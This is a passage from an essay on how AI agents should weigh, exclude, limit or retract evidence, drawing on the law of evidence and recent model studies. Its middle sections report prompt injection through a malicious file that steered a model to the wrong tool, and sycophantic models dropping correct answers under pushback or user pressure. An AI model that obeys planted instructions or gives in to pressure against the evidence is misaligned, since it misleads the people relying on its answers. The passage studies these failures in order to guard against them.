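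The effective number of votes can still hide the worst case, in which every model is wrong. Suppose that three models each err on half of the questions and that no pair has correlated errors. Depending on how the errors line up, all three could be wrong together on 25% of the questions or on none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A calculation from their pairwise correlations had predicted 2.3%. No vote among these models could have got those problems right. (Some of the 17 might be mistakes in the answer key, which would also produce unanimous "errors".)

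The best evidence for combining models comes from Liu (2026). *LLMs as a Jury* compared two ways of choosing between 12 candidate answers from one model. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the model's most frequent answer was right 36.7% of the time, while the answer favoured by a panel of four models from different developers was right 56.7% of the time. On a larger set of olympiad problems, the figures were 65.4% and 72.6%. On GPQA, the panel's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

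The format of the question explains much of this disagreement. Mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so models that fail in different ways rarely give the same one. All four of Liu's models gave the same wrong answer to 0.4% of problems on one large mathematics test, but to 14.3% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. If an agent asks whether a pump is certified, there is only one wrong answer, and every model that errs will give it. Agreement on the pump's serial number would be stronger evidence, because models that err could give many different numbers.

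Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the yes-or-no case directly. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose both error rates are 10%. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared mistakes from 4.2% to 3.3%. If the correlation stays at 0.36, halving both error rates reduces shared mistakes to 2.0%. Gorbett and colleagues found similar results when they judged claims using the internal activity of 15 models. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another method, shared mistakes rose slightly. A more accurate checker may therefore be a better choice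 than one from a different company.

They also describe a check that needs no answer key. The agent asks two models about a claim and its opposite, in separate conversations. If both models accept both statements, they have certainly shared an error. The check misses a shared error if both models accept "the pump passed" and reject "the pump failed" when the pump did fail.

### Counting origins

An agent can apply all this to line (d) before it treats agreement as support:

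1. Trace each supporting item back to the place where it got the claim.
2. Group the items that have a common origin, and count each group once.
3. Multiply likelihood ratios only when there is some reason to think that the groups are independent. If copying is possible, use a lower figure.
4. Pass the result on with the claim, including the number of independent origins.

The first step is hardest when pages don't cite their sources. Jiao and colleagues suggest looking at quotations, publication dates and similar wording. Shared mistakes are especially informative. If two pages give the same wrong serial number for the pump, one probably copied the other, since independent writers would rarely make the same mistake.

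Agreement between models needs similar treatment. If three models all find the word "passed" in the scanned log, their agreement is better evidence that the word is there, but not that the pump passed. To corroborate the claim about the pump, the agent needs another observation of it or a record from someone who made one. The sub-agent should have reported that two pages repeat the maintenance log and that it found no independent source.

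## Excluding a claim, limiting its use, or giving it less weight

Once the agent has traced everything it knows about the sprinkler pump to a single log entry, it could exclude that entry from its reasoning, use it only for certain purposes, or give it less weight. Courts do all three, although critics have long argued that excluding relevant evidence can only make decisions worse.

### The case for admitting everything

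Jeremy Bentham wanted no formal rules restricting the information a court can use, an approach scholars now call freedom of proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought legal procedure should aim directly at "rectitude of decision", meaning the correct application of the law to true findings of fact. In his view, a court should therefore refuse relevant evidence only if it is superfluous, or if producing it would cause too much delay, expense or vexation.

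The argument can be laid out in steps:

1. The aim is a correct decision.
2. Someone who weighs relevant evidence correctly can't expect to decide worse for having it.
3. The person deciding will weigh the evidence correctly, or nearly so.
4. The evidence costs little to obtain.
5. So the person deciding should have it.

The statistician I. J. Good gave a short proof of the second step in 1967. Suppose an agent must choose an action and can first make a free observation, which might have any of several results e. Let U(a, e) be the expected utility of action a given result e. If the agent chooses without looking, the best it can expect is

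max over a of Σ P(e) U(a, e).

If it looks first, it can choose a different action for each result, so it can expect

Σ P(e) [max over a of U(a, e)].

For each possible result, the best action given that result is at least as good as the action the agent would have chosen without looking. This remains true when averaged over all the results, so looking first is at least as good as not looking. It is strictly better if there is some chance of a result that would make a different action better. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) uses a version of this proof and describes it as a simple case of a theorem by David Blackwell.

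Good's proof treats observations as certain, but an agent reading a smudged scan may become more confident that the year is 2025 without becoming certain. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's result to this kind of uncertain evidence.

The theorem also requires that the agent's actions not affect the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about, and that its later choices follow its earlier plans, according to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025). Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's general conclusion clearly false. It can fail when making the observation changes the facts. If the agent asks a dishonest contractor for the pump's certificate, the contractor may forge one.

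### When the reasoner misreads the evidence

The third step is the most likely to fail when an agent reads a log. Good's proof assumes that the agent infers the right probabilities from whatever it sees.

Suppose the agent's other evidence puts the odds that the pump is certified at 1.5 to 1, or 60%. Suppose also that a wrong yes is nine times as bad as a right yes is good, so the agent should answer yes only if it is at least 90% sure. The log entry has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%, so the agent should not say yes. But if it misreads the ratio as 20, it gets odds of 30 to 1, or about 97%, and says yes.

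Score a right yes as +1, a wrong yes as −9 and no answer as 0. The agent expects its answer to be worth about +0.68, but the true figure is

0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 9 = −1.5.

If the agent had excluded the entry, its confidence would have stayed at 60%, and it would have given no answer and scored 0. Reading the entry lowered its score, even though the entry was free, genuine and relevant.

Exclusion also has a downside, because some entries that look very strong really are. When the ratio really is 20, saying yes is worth +0.68, and an agent that excludes the entry gives that up. With these numbers, excluding all such entries is better than trusting them all only if fewer than about 69% are as strong as they look.

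Giving a claim less weight is better than excluding it if the agent knows how much less weight to give and can do so. For example, if the agent knew that it overstated log entries by a factor of ten, it could divide by ten and reach the right answer every time.

People often explain Good's theorem by saying that an agent can always ignore free information. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) examines how much the ability to ignore information matters for an agent that works with a range of probabilities and judges each option by its worst expected result. Free information can't hurt this agent if it may ignore the signal, but can hurt it if it must act on the signal. Whether an agent can ignore what it has read also matters when it misreads evidence, though that is a different problem.

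### Arguments for fixed rules

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defends exclusion on the ground that people make mistakes when they judge evidence. If hearsay is generally unreliable, and judges are bad at picking out the reliable cases, excluding all of it may produce fewer mistakes than deciding case by case. The rule will sometimes exclude good evidence, but a judge who could make exceptions would also make some in the wrong cases. Schauer adds that professional judges may need such rules as much as jurors do, partly because judges may overrate their own abilities.

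Dale Nance sees many exclusionary rules as a way to make lawyers produce the best evidence reasonably available. A lawyer who can't use a second-hand report has to find the person who made the original statement. In 1872 James Fitzjames Stephen similarly worried that judges might be too lazy to look beyond second-hand reports if the law let them use those. This is probably the most useful of the arguments for an agent. If it can't base its answer on "contractor says pump passed", it has to look for the certificate or the test sheet. Once it has looked and found nothing better, continuing to exclude the entry only loses information.

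Alex Stein argues that exclusion allocates the risk of error between the parties. When one side relies on hearsay, the other can't question whoever made the statement, so exclusion protects the other side from mistakes it had no chance to expose. An agent could apply this idea by refusing to answer "certified" on second-hand evidence, while still letting such evidence prompt a warning, because a false "certified" endangers everyone in the building and a false "not certified" means another test for the manager.

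A reasoner may also need protection from whoever chooses what it sees. Around 2000, many commentators praised Enron as exceptionally innovative. Much of this praise was arguably true, but it drew investors' attention away from the risks the company was taking. If promoters can find something flattering to say about almost any company, their praise has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and investors are right to give it no weight. A rule of relying on audited accounts is an easy way to do that. An agent should be similarly wary of favourable test results on a contractor's own website, where the failures are unlikely to appear.

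These arguments share a weakness, because they depend on how outcomes with the rules compare with outcomes without them. Alvin Goldman and Larry Laudan have both objected that there is no strong empirical evidence for the benefits that defenders of exclusion expect. Even if people misjudge hearsay, they may not misjudge it badly enough to justify excluding it.

### Jurors and judges

Experiments with mock juries give this doubt some support. In the early 1990s, Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos found that adding hearsay to a description of a trial had no significant effect on verdicts. Margaret Bull Kovera, Roger Park and Steven Penrod found that mock jurors were more sceptical of hearsay witnesses than of eyewitnesses. If real jurors already discount hearsay, there is less reason to keep it from them. But a null result in a small experiment doesn't show that jurors discount hearsay by the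 right amount.

People do much worse when they have to ignore something completely. Nancy Steblay and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies, with 8,474 participants in total, in which mock jurors heard inadmissible evidence. The evidence moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and a judge's instruction to disregard it did not reliably remove the effect. Jurors complied better when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible.

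Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski (2005) gave hypothetical cases to more than 200 American judges. In one, some judges learned that the plaintiff had demanded $10 million during settlement talks, which they were not supposed to consider. Those judges awarded about $2.2 million on average, compared with about $800,000 from judges who hadn't heard of the demand. Judges also had trouble ignoring privileged conversations and an alleged rape victim's sexual history, even when they had ruled the information inadmissible themselves. But they were able to disregard a confession that police had obtained in violation of the right to counsel.

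This result is awkward for Bentham's critics because a judge sitting without a jury has to look at evidence to decide whether to exclude it. If the judge can't then forget it, exclusion may achieve little, and some scholars conclude that the judge might as well admit the evidence and give it the weight it deserves. An agent that reads a log entry and then rules it inadmissible is in the same position as the judge.

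### Telling a model to disregard something

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that grade texts are influenced by an earlier grade. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt called the text a revision and gave a low earlier score, picked at random. This lowered the scores of seven models, by an average of 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1.

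Taking an earlier grade into account isn't necessarily a mistake, since nobody told the models that it was random. A more revealing test told them to disregard earlier scores and revision history. When GPT-4.1 graded one summary, the earlier score lowered its grade by 0.43 points without this instruction and 0.46 with it. Asking the model to reason through each criterion increased the drop to 0.63. The instruction did stop GPT-4.1 from following the size of the earlier score, so a 1.0 and a 3.9 now lowered the grade by about the same amount.

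The same instruction worked better on a task with fixed categories. GPT-4.1 checked 219 marketing messages for compliance, sometimes with a wrong label attached. Without the instruction, the wrong label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the instruction, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the label. The instruction did not remove all of the label's effect on another 222 messages, which an earlier classifier had got wrong. Given the instruction, GPT-4.1 corrected 29.7% of them when it saw no label and 22.5% when it saw the classifier's wrong label.

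A model may also overcorrect. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and told them not to reveal it while writing a story. The word never appeared, but all five frontier models gave clues through topic, imagery and setting, and a guesser could match stories to secrets up to 79% of the time. When told more firmly to hide the word, some models steered so far from it that the avoidance became a clue. An agent told to ignore the contractor's claim might similarly lean too far towards "not certified".

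General instructions about evidence also have side effects. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested an instruction to answer only from context that applies to the question and otherwise abstain. When models saw only a passage that didn't apply, the rate at which they chose the wrong answer it suggested fell from 29% to 15%. But their accuracy with a good passage also fell, from 98.7% to 91.3%.

Labelling a source as weak can work better than telling a model to ignore it. In the experiment with replaced internet standards, Shah and colleagues also presented the incomplete record as an unverified note from an automated tagger. This had much the same effect as warning that the record was incomplete. Most of the models seem to have gone back to judging from the documents and making the mistakes that came with that.

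### Removing the text

If a model can't reliably ignore a passage, the alternative is to remove it. A model stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them, and each token's results depend on all the text before it. Deleting only the results for the bad passage therefore leaves its influence on the results for everything after it. To remove that influence completely, the software has to delete the passage and process all the later text again.

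Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, compared several methods on questions about long documents. They inserted passages that had misled one small model, Qwen3-8B, and then tested ways of removing their influence. The table gives the share of correct answers from another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on three sets of questions:

| Method | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | IIRC |
|---|---|---|---|
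| Delete the passage and reprocess later text | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| KVEraser | 93.8% | 89.5% | 94.2% |
| Delete only the passage's stored results | 78.9% | 63.2% | 72.5% |
| Tell the model to ignore the passage | 64.4% | 32.6% | 44.9% |

The first row is 100% because Li and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the passage. KVEraser, their own method, replaces the passage's stored results with new ones trained to cancel the passage's influence. In the tests on Qwen3-8B, full reprocessing took 2.9 to 4.4 times as long as KVEraser.

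They also tested Qwen3-8B on 100 tasks in which a malicious file contained instructions to use the wrong tool. When told to disregard the file, the model still chose that tool in 38 tasks. Larger models may be better at following an instruction to disregard a file, but deletion doesn't depend on the model following one.

The rest of each document in these tests would have been the same without the misleading passage. In a trace, however, the agent wrote much of the later text after reading the earlier text. If someone deletes the log entry from the pump trace and reprocesses the rest, the agent's note "pump certified May 2025" will still be there.

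*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) studied this problem in chatbots with long-term memory. Users told two small OpenAI models facts about themselves and later asked the models to forget one. The models still answered 96% and 98.5% of questions about the facts they had been asked to forget. On another dataset, GPT-5 nano's accuracy on such facts rose from 89% to 95% after the request. Ohrimenko suggests that this happened because the request repeated the fact, which put it closer to the question.

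Ohrimenko's own system, DeLLM, records which messages were in the model's context when it wrote each reply. If a user deletes a message, DeLLM also deletes every reply written with that message in context, every reply written with one of those replies in context, and so on. The models then answered only 2.5% of the questions, close to the 1% to 1.7% they answered with no memory. Deleting messages by similarity of meaning could remove as much as DeLLM did only by also deleting so many unrelated messages that accuracy on the facts users wanted to keep fell from 100% to 25.8%.

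DeLLM's rule can also delete too much, because it assumes that everything in the context influenced the reply. If the context always includes the previous exchange, deleting one message means deleting the whole conversation after it. DeLLM avoids this by giving the model only the five most relevant messages. That works for a chatbot answering questions about a person, but an agent working on a long task may need much more context.

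### Using a claim for one purpose only

An agent can often limit how it uses a claim instead of removing it. In *Subramaniam v Public Prosecutor* (1956), a man charged by British authorities in Malaya with possessing ammunition argued that guerrillas had captured him and forced him to act under threat. The trial judge refused to let him repeat what the guerrillas had said, treating it as hearsay. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal, disagreed because he was offering their words to show that he had reason to be afraid, not to prove that they were true. The threats could show this whether or not the guerrillas meant them.

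Under Rule 105, an American judge who admits evidence for only one purpose must tell the jury so if a party asks in time. Rule 703 similarly limits the use of information that a jury hears only to help it assess an expert's opinion. Given the experiments on disregarding evidence, jurors may find such instructions hard to follow, because they have to believe that somebody said something without inferring that it is true.

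An agent can similarly hold a claim in its trace as a hypothesis. It may use "contractor says pump passed, 12 May 2025" to decide where to look, for example by searching for a certificate from that contractor dated around 12 May or asking the manager for the test sheet. These steps are worthwhile if the claim might be true. But the agent may not rely on the entry to tell the manager that the pump is certified.

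The agent may also reason from the hypothesis, as long as it keeps the condition in its conclusion. For example, it may conclude, "If the pump received a 24-month certificate on 12 May 2025, the certificate runs to 12 May 2027." But the agent may drop the "if" when it writes its next note. Louck and colleagues found that agents reasoned from a false claim even after attributing it to its publisher, which suggests that wording alone won't prevent this. The software could instead store each claim's permitted use separately from its text, and reject any final answer that cites a search-only claim as support.

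### Striking a claim and everything built on it

Sometimes the agent accepts a claim and only later discovers that it shouldn't have. It then needs to find everything that depended on the claim. Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system (1979) stores the reasons for each belief and withdraws beliefs that lose their support. A simplified version works like this:

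1. For each claim, record every set of other claims that would be enough to support it.
2. When a claim turns out to be bad, strike it and suspend everything that depends on it, directly or through other claims.
3. Restore any suspended claim that still has a complete set of supports among the claims that remain.
4. Repeat the third step until there is nothing left to restore.

Suspending everything first prevents claims from supporting each other after their original source has gone. Otherwise, if two web pages cite each other, each would count as a reason to keep the other. Following the links all the way also matters. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) proves that removing only the claims that depend directly on a withdrawn premise is incomplete. In the pump trace, that would remove "pump certified May 2025" but leave the expiry date calculated from it.

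Suppose the agent discovers that the log belongs to the pump in the next building, so it strikes the claim "this log describes the manager's pump". The table shows what happens to the other claims if the agent has no other evidence, and if it has also found a genuine certificate for the right pump, dated May 2025.

| Claim | Recorded support | No certificate found | Certificate found |
|---|---|---|---|
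| The clerk wrote that the contractor reported a pass | The scan | Stays | Stays |
| Two sources confirm that the manager's pump passed | Copies of the log, and that the log describes this pump | Goes | Goes |
| The manager's pump was certified in May 2025 | The log entry and that the log describes this pump; or the certificate | Goes | Stays |
| Certificates last 24 months | Recalled from training | Stays | Stays |
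| The certificate runs to May 2027 | Certification in May 2025 and the 24-month term | Goes | Stays |

(The table uses the support that the agent relied on. The log entry was never good support for "certified", and the 24-month term still needs checking.)

The second row shows why recording where sources came from is important. If the sub-agent had reported two independent sources, the algorithm would have kept "certified" in both cases. A removed claim may still be true. The pump may well be certified, but the agent no longer has a reason to say so.

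In 1986 Johan de Kleer developed a different version, the assumption-based truth maintenance system. It labels each claim with the sets of assumptions from which it follows, so the agent can keep several possibilities open at once. The expiry date might be labelled with two sets, "the log describes this pump and the term is 24 months" and "the certificate is genuine and the term is 24 months". If the agent rejects the assumption about the log, it discards the first set and keeps the second. The labels are also a convenient way to keep the condition attached to a hypothesis.

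Doyle's and de Kleer's systems received their dependencies in a formal notation, while an agent's notes are in ordinary language. *PACMI* (2026), a self-described truth maintenance system for agents' memories, uses a language model to work out how new evidence relates to old notes. The model may infer connections that don't exist. *TRACE* (2026) therefore uses a scanner to propose pairs of statements that might conflict and a verifier to check each pair against the original observations. In its example, a later conversation about trains doesn't invalidate an existing travel itinerary, but a confirmed change of destination can. Both steps still depend on a model's judgement, so they may miss some dependencies.

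An agent can record its reasons more easily when it makes the claim. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) tested agent memory that stores the basis for each verdict. In the main setting, it was nearly as safe as checking everything again and needed 37% fewer verification calls. This helps only with the reasons the agent records, and models often fail to mention what influenced them. If the agent said "certified" partly because the manager wanted a quick answer, the records may not include that reason.

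DeLLM's method doesn't have that problem because it tracks what was in the model's context instead of the reasons the model gave. But it would also delete the 24-month figure if the agent recalled it while the log was in its context. That loss seems acceptable when removing a malicious instruction or a private fact. For an ordinary mistake, truth maintenance is usually better because it keeps conclusions that have other support.

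### Keeping a conclusion that still has support

Language models do surprisingly badly at this last part. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (November 2026), Park, Lim and Choi tested how ten open-weight models respond when a piece of evidence is withdrawn. In their simplest task, the model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if none had it, the one with the highest score. For example, candidates A, B and C scored 7, 9 and 5, and B had priority. The model chose B. The researchers then withdrew B's priority and asked again. The correct answer was still B, because B had the highest score. In other cases, another candidate had the highest score, so the correct answer changed.

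Park and colleagues used three established reasoning datasets as well. They asked the second question in two ways, with the models either answering directly or writing brief reasoning first. The figures are average accuracy across the ten models:

| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay: direct | Answer should stay: with reasoning | Answer should change: direct | Answer should change: with reasoning |
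|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| bAbI (tracking events) | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO (logic) | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

Every model presumably understood the rule in the first task, since they all answered correctly at first. Yet when they answered directly, they gave up a correct answer more than half the time. Some of the written reasoning suggests they did so because they treated the loss of one reason for choosing a candidate as a reason against it. After the researchers withdrew a candidate's priority, models sometimes excluded that candidate altogether and compared only the others.

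The wording of the exchange may have contributed. People who withdraw a fact and immediately repeat the question usually expect a different answer, so a model trained on human conversation might guess that it should change its answer. Results also varied widely between models, with Llama-3.1-8B keeping the right candidate 91.1% of the time and Qwen3-14B 17.1%. All ten models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and the largest current models may do better.

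Asking the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of only 3.2 percentage points when the answer should have stayed the same and they answered directly. Fine-tuning on examples of each task raised it by 31.5 to 53.2 points. But training on the candidate task alone improved accuracy on the other three by only 2.0 to 6.0 points, so the models may have learned the pattern of each task more than a general method for revising beliefs.

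This looks like the opposite of what happened in the experiments on disregarding evidence, where models were still influenced by something they should have ignored. Both failures could happen because the model has the old text, the old answer and the new instruction in its context, and nothing forces it to work out the answer again from what remains. Park and colleagues suggest that external memory and symbolic reasoning might help by making the dependencies explicit. For the pump, ordinary software could run the truth maintenance algorithm and pass the remaining claims to the model in a new context. If a genuine certificate is among them, the model can answer from it without seeing the log for the wrong pump.

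## What courts have that a lone agent lacks

Software can strike a bad claim and restart the model without it, but the agent still lacks other parts of a trial. If the pump's certification came up in a lawsuit, the contractor would have to swear an oath and answer questions from a lawyer who wanted to show that the pump had never been certified. A judge would keep some of the evidence from the jury, and the jury's verdict would usually end the matter. Many rules of evidence make sense only because trials have these features.

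The pump agent works alone, but it can reopen the original log within seconds, send a tool the same query a hundred times, and change its answer next week.

### Cross-examination

The hearsay rule depends heavily on cross-examination. If lawyers couldn't question live witnesses, courts would have much less reason to prefer live testimony to written reports.

Although an agent can't question a page, it can question a model, and researchers have automated the questioning. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) takes a model's answer and explanation, extracts the facts from both, and writes yes-or-no follow-up questions along with the answers that the explanation implies. If the model gives a different answer, it is being inconsistent. *PICon* (2026) does something similar to models that play invented people. Its questioner assumes the identity is fake and asks for one detail after another, such as the employer,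 the job title, the manager's name and the route to work.

This would have helped with line (d). If asked which two sources confirmed the test, the sub-agent would have had to name two pages, and asking where each page got its information might have exposed the copying. But that works because the agent can look up the answers. If there is nothing to look up, questioning can reveal only contradictions, and a false story may not contain any.

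Lawyers also pressure witnesses, hoping that a false story will give way more easily than a true one, but with models it often doesn't.

### What a challenge does to a correct answer

Several experiments have measured how often models give up correct answers when challenged. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a user simply pushed back, for instance by asking "Are you sure?" In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) removed the social pressure and showed each of seven models a single argument for a wrong option. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small models the answers of six simulated peers, without reasons. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) had models revise their answers with no outside information.

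| Experiment | Challenge | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* | Pushback from a user | 41.8% and 43.1% | 12.5% and 14.0% |
| Nikeghbal and colleagues | One argument for a wrong option | 17.5% to 97.3% | Not tested |
| Qu and colleagues | Six peers who all agree | 62.9% (15.6% if the peers disagree) | 51.5% (32.7% if the peers disagree) |
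| *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics | Request to revise | 19.1% | About 35% |

Suppose a model starts out right on 80% of questions, and a challenge makes it abandon 42% of its right answers and correct 13% of its wrong ones, roughly the rates in the first row. Challenging every answer would lower its accuracy to 49%. Challenges would raise its accuracy only if it had started out right less than about 24% of the time. Llama's revisions in the last row raised its accuracy by 25.5 points, but it had initially solved only about 17% of the problems. A larger Llama model answering yes-or-no questions corrected 122 errors but overturned 159 right answers.

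These comparisons are a little unfair to the models, because the questions they got wrong were probably harder, and being told that an answer is wrong doesn't supply the right one. Most of the models were also small or ran with their reasoning modes turned off. Still, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% of its right answers in the experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues. All seven models gave way more often, by 7.1 points on average, when told that they had written the opposing argument in an earlier session. An agent that uses its own old notes to challenge its answers is likely to have the same problem.

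A model may change its answer because it has found a mistake or because it is giving in. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tried to separate the two by replaying the same conversation with and without one line of pushback. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly responded to a challenge by redoing the calculation. It showed its working in 15% of replies without a challenge and in 70% to 91% after most of the polite challenges, and when it showed its working, its final answer was usually right. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in without showing new working, and when a user stated the opposite answer, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

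Huang and Zhang also gave Sonnet worked solutions, some with an error planted in one step, and presented them as its own. Under one challenge it dropped 57% of the faulty solutions and 6% of the sound ones, and under another, 38% and 4%. In both cases it was about 9.5 times as likely to drop a faulty solution as a sound one, so the questioning helped expose errors, as cross-examination is meant to. But on a fresh set of problems it was no longer clear that correct working protected a solution from being dropped, and all of these results come from one model. A model's response to one kind of challenge is also a poor guide to its response to another. On moral questions, a user's contrary opinion moved GPT-5-mini far more than a mild expression of doubt did, while the reverse was true for Haiku.

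People seem to be better than models at revising their answers. According to *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), they revise less often, but a larger share of their revisions are improvements.

An agent should therefore ask a source for something the agent can check, such as the certificate number or the log line containing the word "certified", rather than ask whether the source is sure. It can also put the original question to the source in a new session, without mentioning the first answer. A court can't do this, because a human witness remembers testifying before.

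Fetching the original again is usually worthwhile too, but it can introduce errors. In one setup in *Return or Revise?* (2026), models that revised draft answers using retrieved passages corrected 9.3% of the drafts but made 3.1% wrong. Sometimes they replaced a correct answer even though the top passage stated it. An agent that reopens the log should compare its claim with the log's exact words before rewriting anything.

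### Confronting a machine

American courts mostly deny that anyone can confront a machine. At a trial in 2019, Pennsylvania prosecutors used a report from ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, to show that Angelo Weeden had fired a gun. The appeal court said that no one can cross-examine a report that a computer generated automatically. Welton (2024), in *Meaningful Machine Confrontation*, replies that the court could have let Weeden test the report in other ways, by giving him ShotSpotter's error rates or letting him question its programmers. One Massachusetts police station had reported that ShotSpotter worked less than half the time.

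Welton compares several substitutes for cross-examination and argues that the right one depends on the machine. Each has a rough counterpart for the pump agent:

| Method | Where it works best | Counterpart for the pump agent |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony from operators or programmers | Operators make judgement calls, or the code is very complex | Ask whoever instructed the sub-agent what they meant by "confirm" |
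| Disclosure of source code | The machine follows written rules | Read the script that matches log entries to pumps |
| Disclosure of error rates, maintenance records and earlier outputs | The machine learned from examples, or its parts wear out | Find out how often the scanning tool misreads handwritten dates |
| Running the machine on chosen inputs | The machine learned from examples, or weighs many inputs | Give the sub-agent a log that says "failed" and see whether it still confirms the test |

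Source code is the least useful of these for a language model, because it reveals little about what the model learned in training. Earlier outputs can matter more than they seem to. In a New York case that Welton cites, prosecutors disclosed a facial-recognition program's top 13 possible matches and withheld the other 230. An agent that reads only the first search result likewise misses most of what its tool found.

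The last method, experimenting with the machine, suits agents especially well because they can do it in a few minutes, while a defence lawyer needs a court order and often an expert. It works less well when nobody can reproduce the original input, as in Welton's example of a lie-detector test. A web page that has changed since the agent read it poses the same problem unless the software kept a copy.

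### The oath

Under Rule 603, a witness must swear or affirm to testify truthfully, in a form meant to impress that duty on the witness's conscience. Lying under oath is a crime. If witnesses had no conscience and faced no punishment, courts would have no reason to prefer sworn statements.

A model can recite an oath, but it faces no penalty if its next sentence is false. Developers can penalize false statements in training, which may make a model more honest in general, but this doesn't give the model anything to lose if it makes a false claim about a particular pump.

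Penalties can still deter people from making false claims. Suppose a contractor gains $2,000 by reporting a false pass and has a 5% chance of being caught. If the contractor cares only about money, the penalty has to exceed $40,000 for the lie to lose money on average. A signed certificate that exposes the contractor to a large claim for damages is therefore better evidence than a remark to a clerk, and the agent can ask for one. Penalties can't deter tools and sub-agents, so the agent has to rely on their record of past mistakes.

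### Someone with a reason to object

American judges generally don't enforce the rules of evidence unless a party asks. Rule 103 requires a timely objection, and if nobody objects to hearsay, the jury may usually consider it. Other rules also depend on having an opponent. The low threshold for authentication is tolerable because the other side can still challenge a document in front of the jury. Judges generally admit a business record unless the opponent shows a reason to distrust it.

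Nobody in the pump trace wants the answer to be no, and the manager would probably prefer a yes. A rule that applied only when someone asked for it would never apply, so the agent's software has to run its checks automatically.

A developer could instead appoint a second model to object. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested a similar setup in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers about little-known scientific and technical developments, and a judge chose between them. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single advocate argued for one answer and took questions from the judge, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that an opponent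 may help judges in a way that questions alone do not, though 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The results with AI judges were mixed. In tests where the researchers gave the judges no prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance, and a small Gemma model's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. So an agent that appoints its own opponent may become less accurate, depending on which model judges the debate.

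An appointed opponent also lacks a real opponent's motive. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs, so a model assigned to object to a claim it accepts may object weakly. It may also object so persuasively that the agent rejects a true claim. In the experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues, the models that were hardest to mislead also wrote the most effective arguments for wrong answers.

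Persuasiveness is a poor guide in either case. The second model would be more useful if it had to point to something in the record, such as "the entry contains no certificate number", and if the agent ignored objections it couldn't check.

### Separate roles and a final verdict

Rule 103 also tells judges to keep inadmissible evidence away from the jury as far as practicable. This does little good when the same model decides what to admit and then weighs it, because models are bad at ignoring what they have seen. Software can easily separate the two jobs by passing only the admitted claims to a second copy of the model in a new context, whereas a court would have to summon a new jury. But the second copy never sees the excluded claims, so it can't notice if the first excluded one by mistake.

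A court also has to reach a decision. The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the law then makes it hard to reopen the case. In federal court, a convicted defendant normally has three years to seek a new trial on newly discovered evidence, and a party to a civil case has one year. An agent can often leave a question open. It may answer "not confirmed", look again tomorrow, and correct itself if the certificate turns up.

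An agent can reasonably use weak evidence provisionally while it is free to reopen the question, but that freedom ends when somebody acts on the answer. If the manager cancels this year's pump test because the agent said yes, a correction after a fire comes too late. The agent should therefore set its standard of evidence by what the manager is about to do, not by how easily it can edit its own notes.

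### Aims other than truth

Some rules of evidence would survive even if they did not make verdicts more accurate. The Sixth Amendment gives a criminal defendant the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him." In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), Michael Crawford was on trial for stabbing a man and claimed self-defence. His wife didn't testify, because of the state's marital privilege, so the prosecution played the jury her recorded statement to the police. The state's highest court thought the recording was reliable enough to use.

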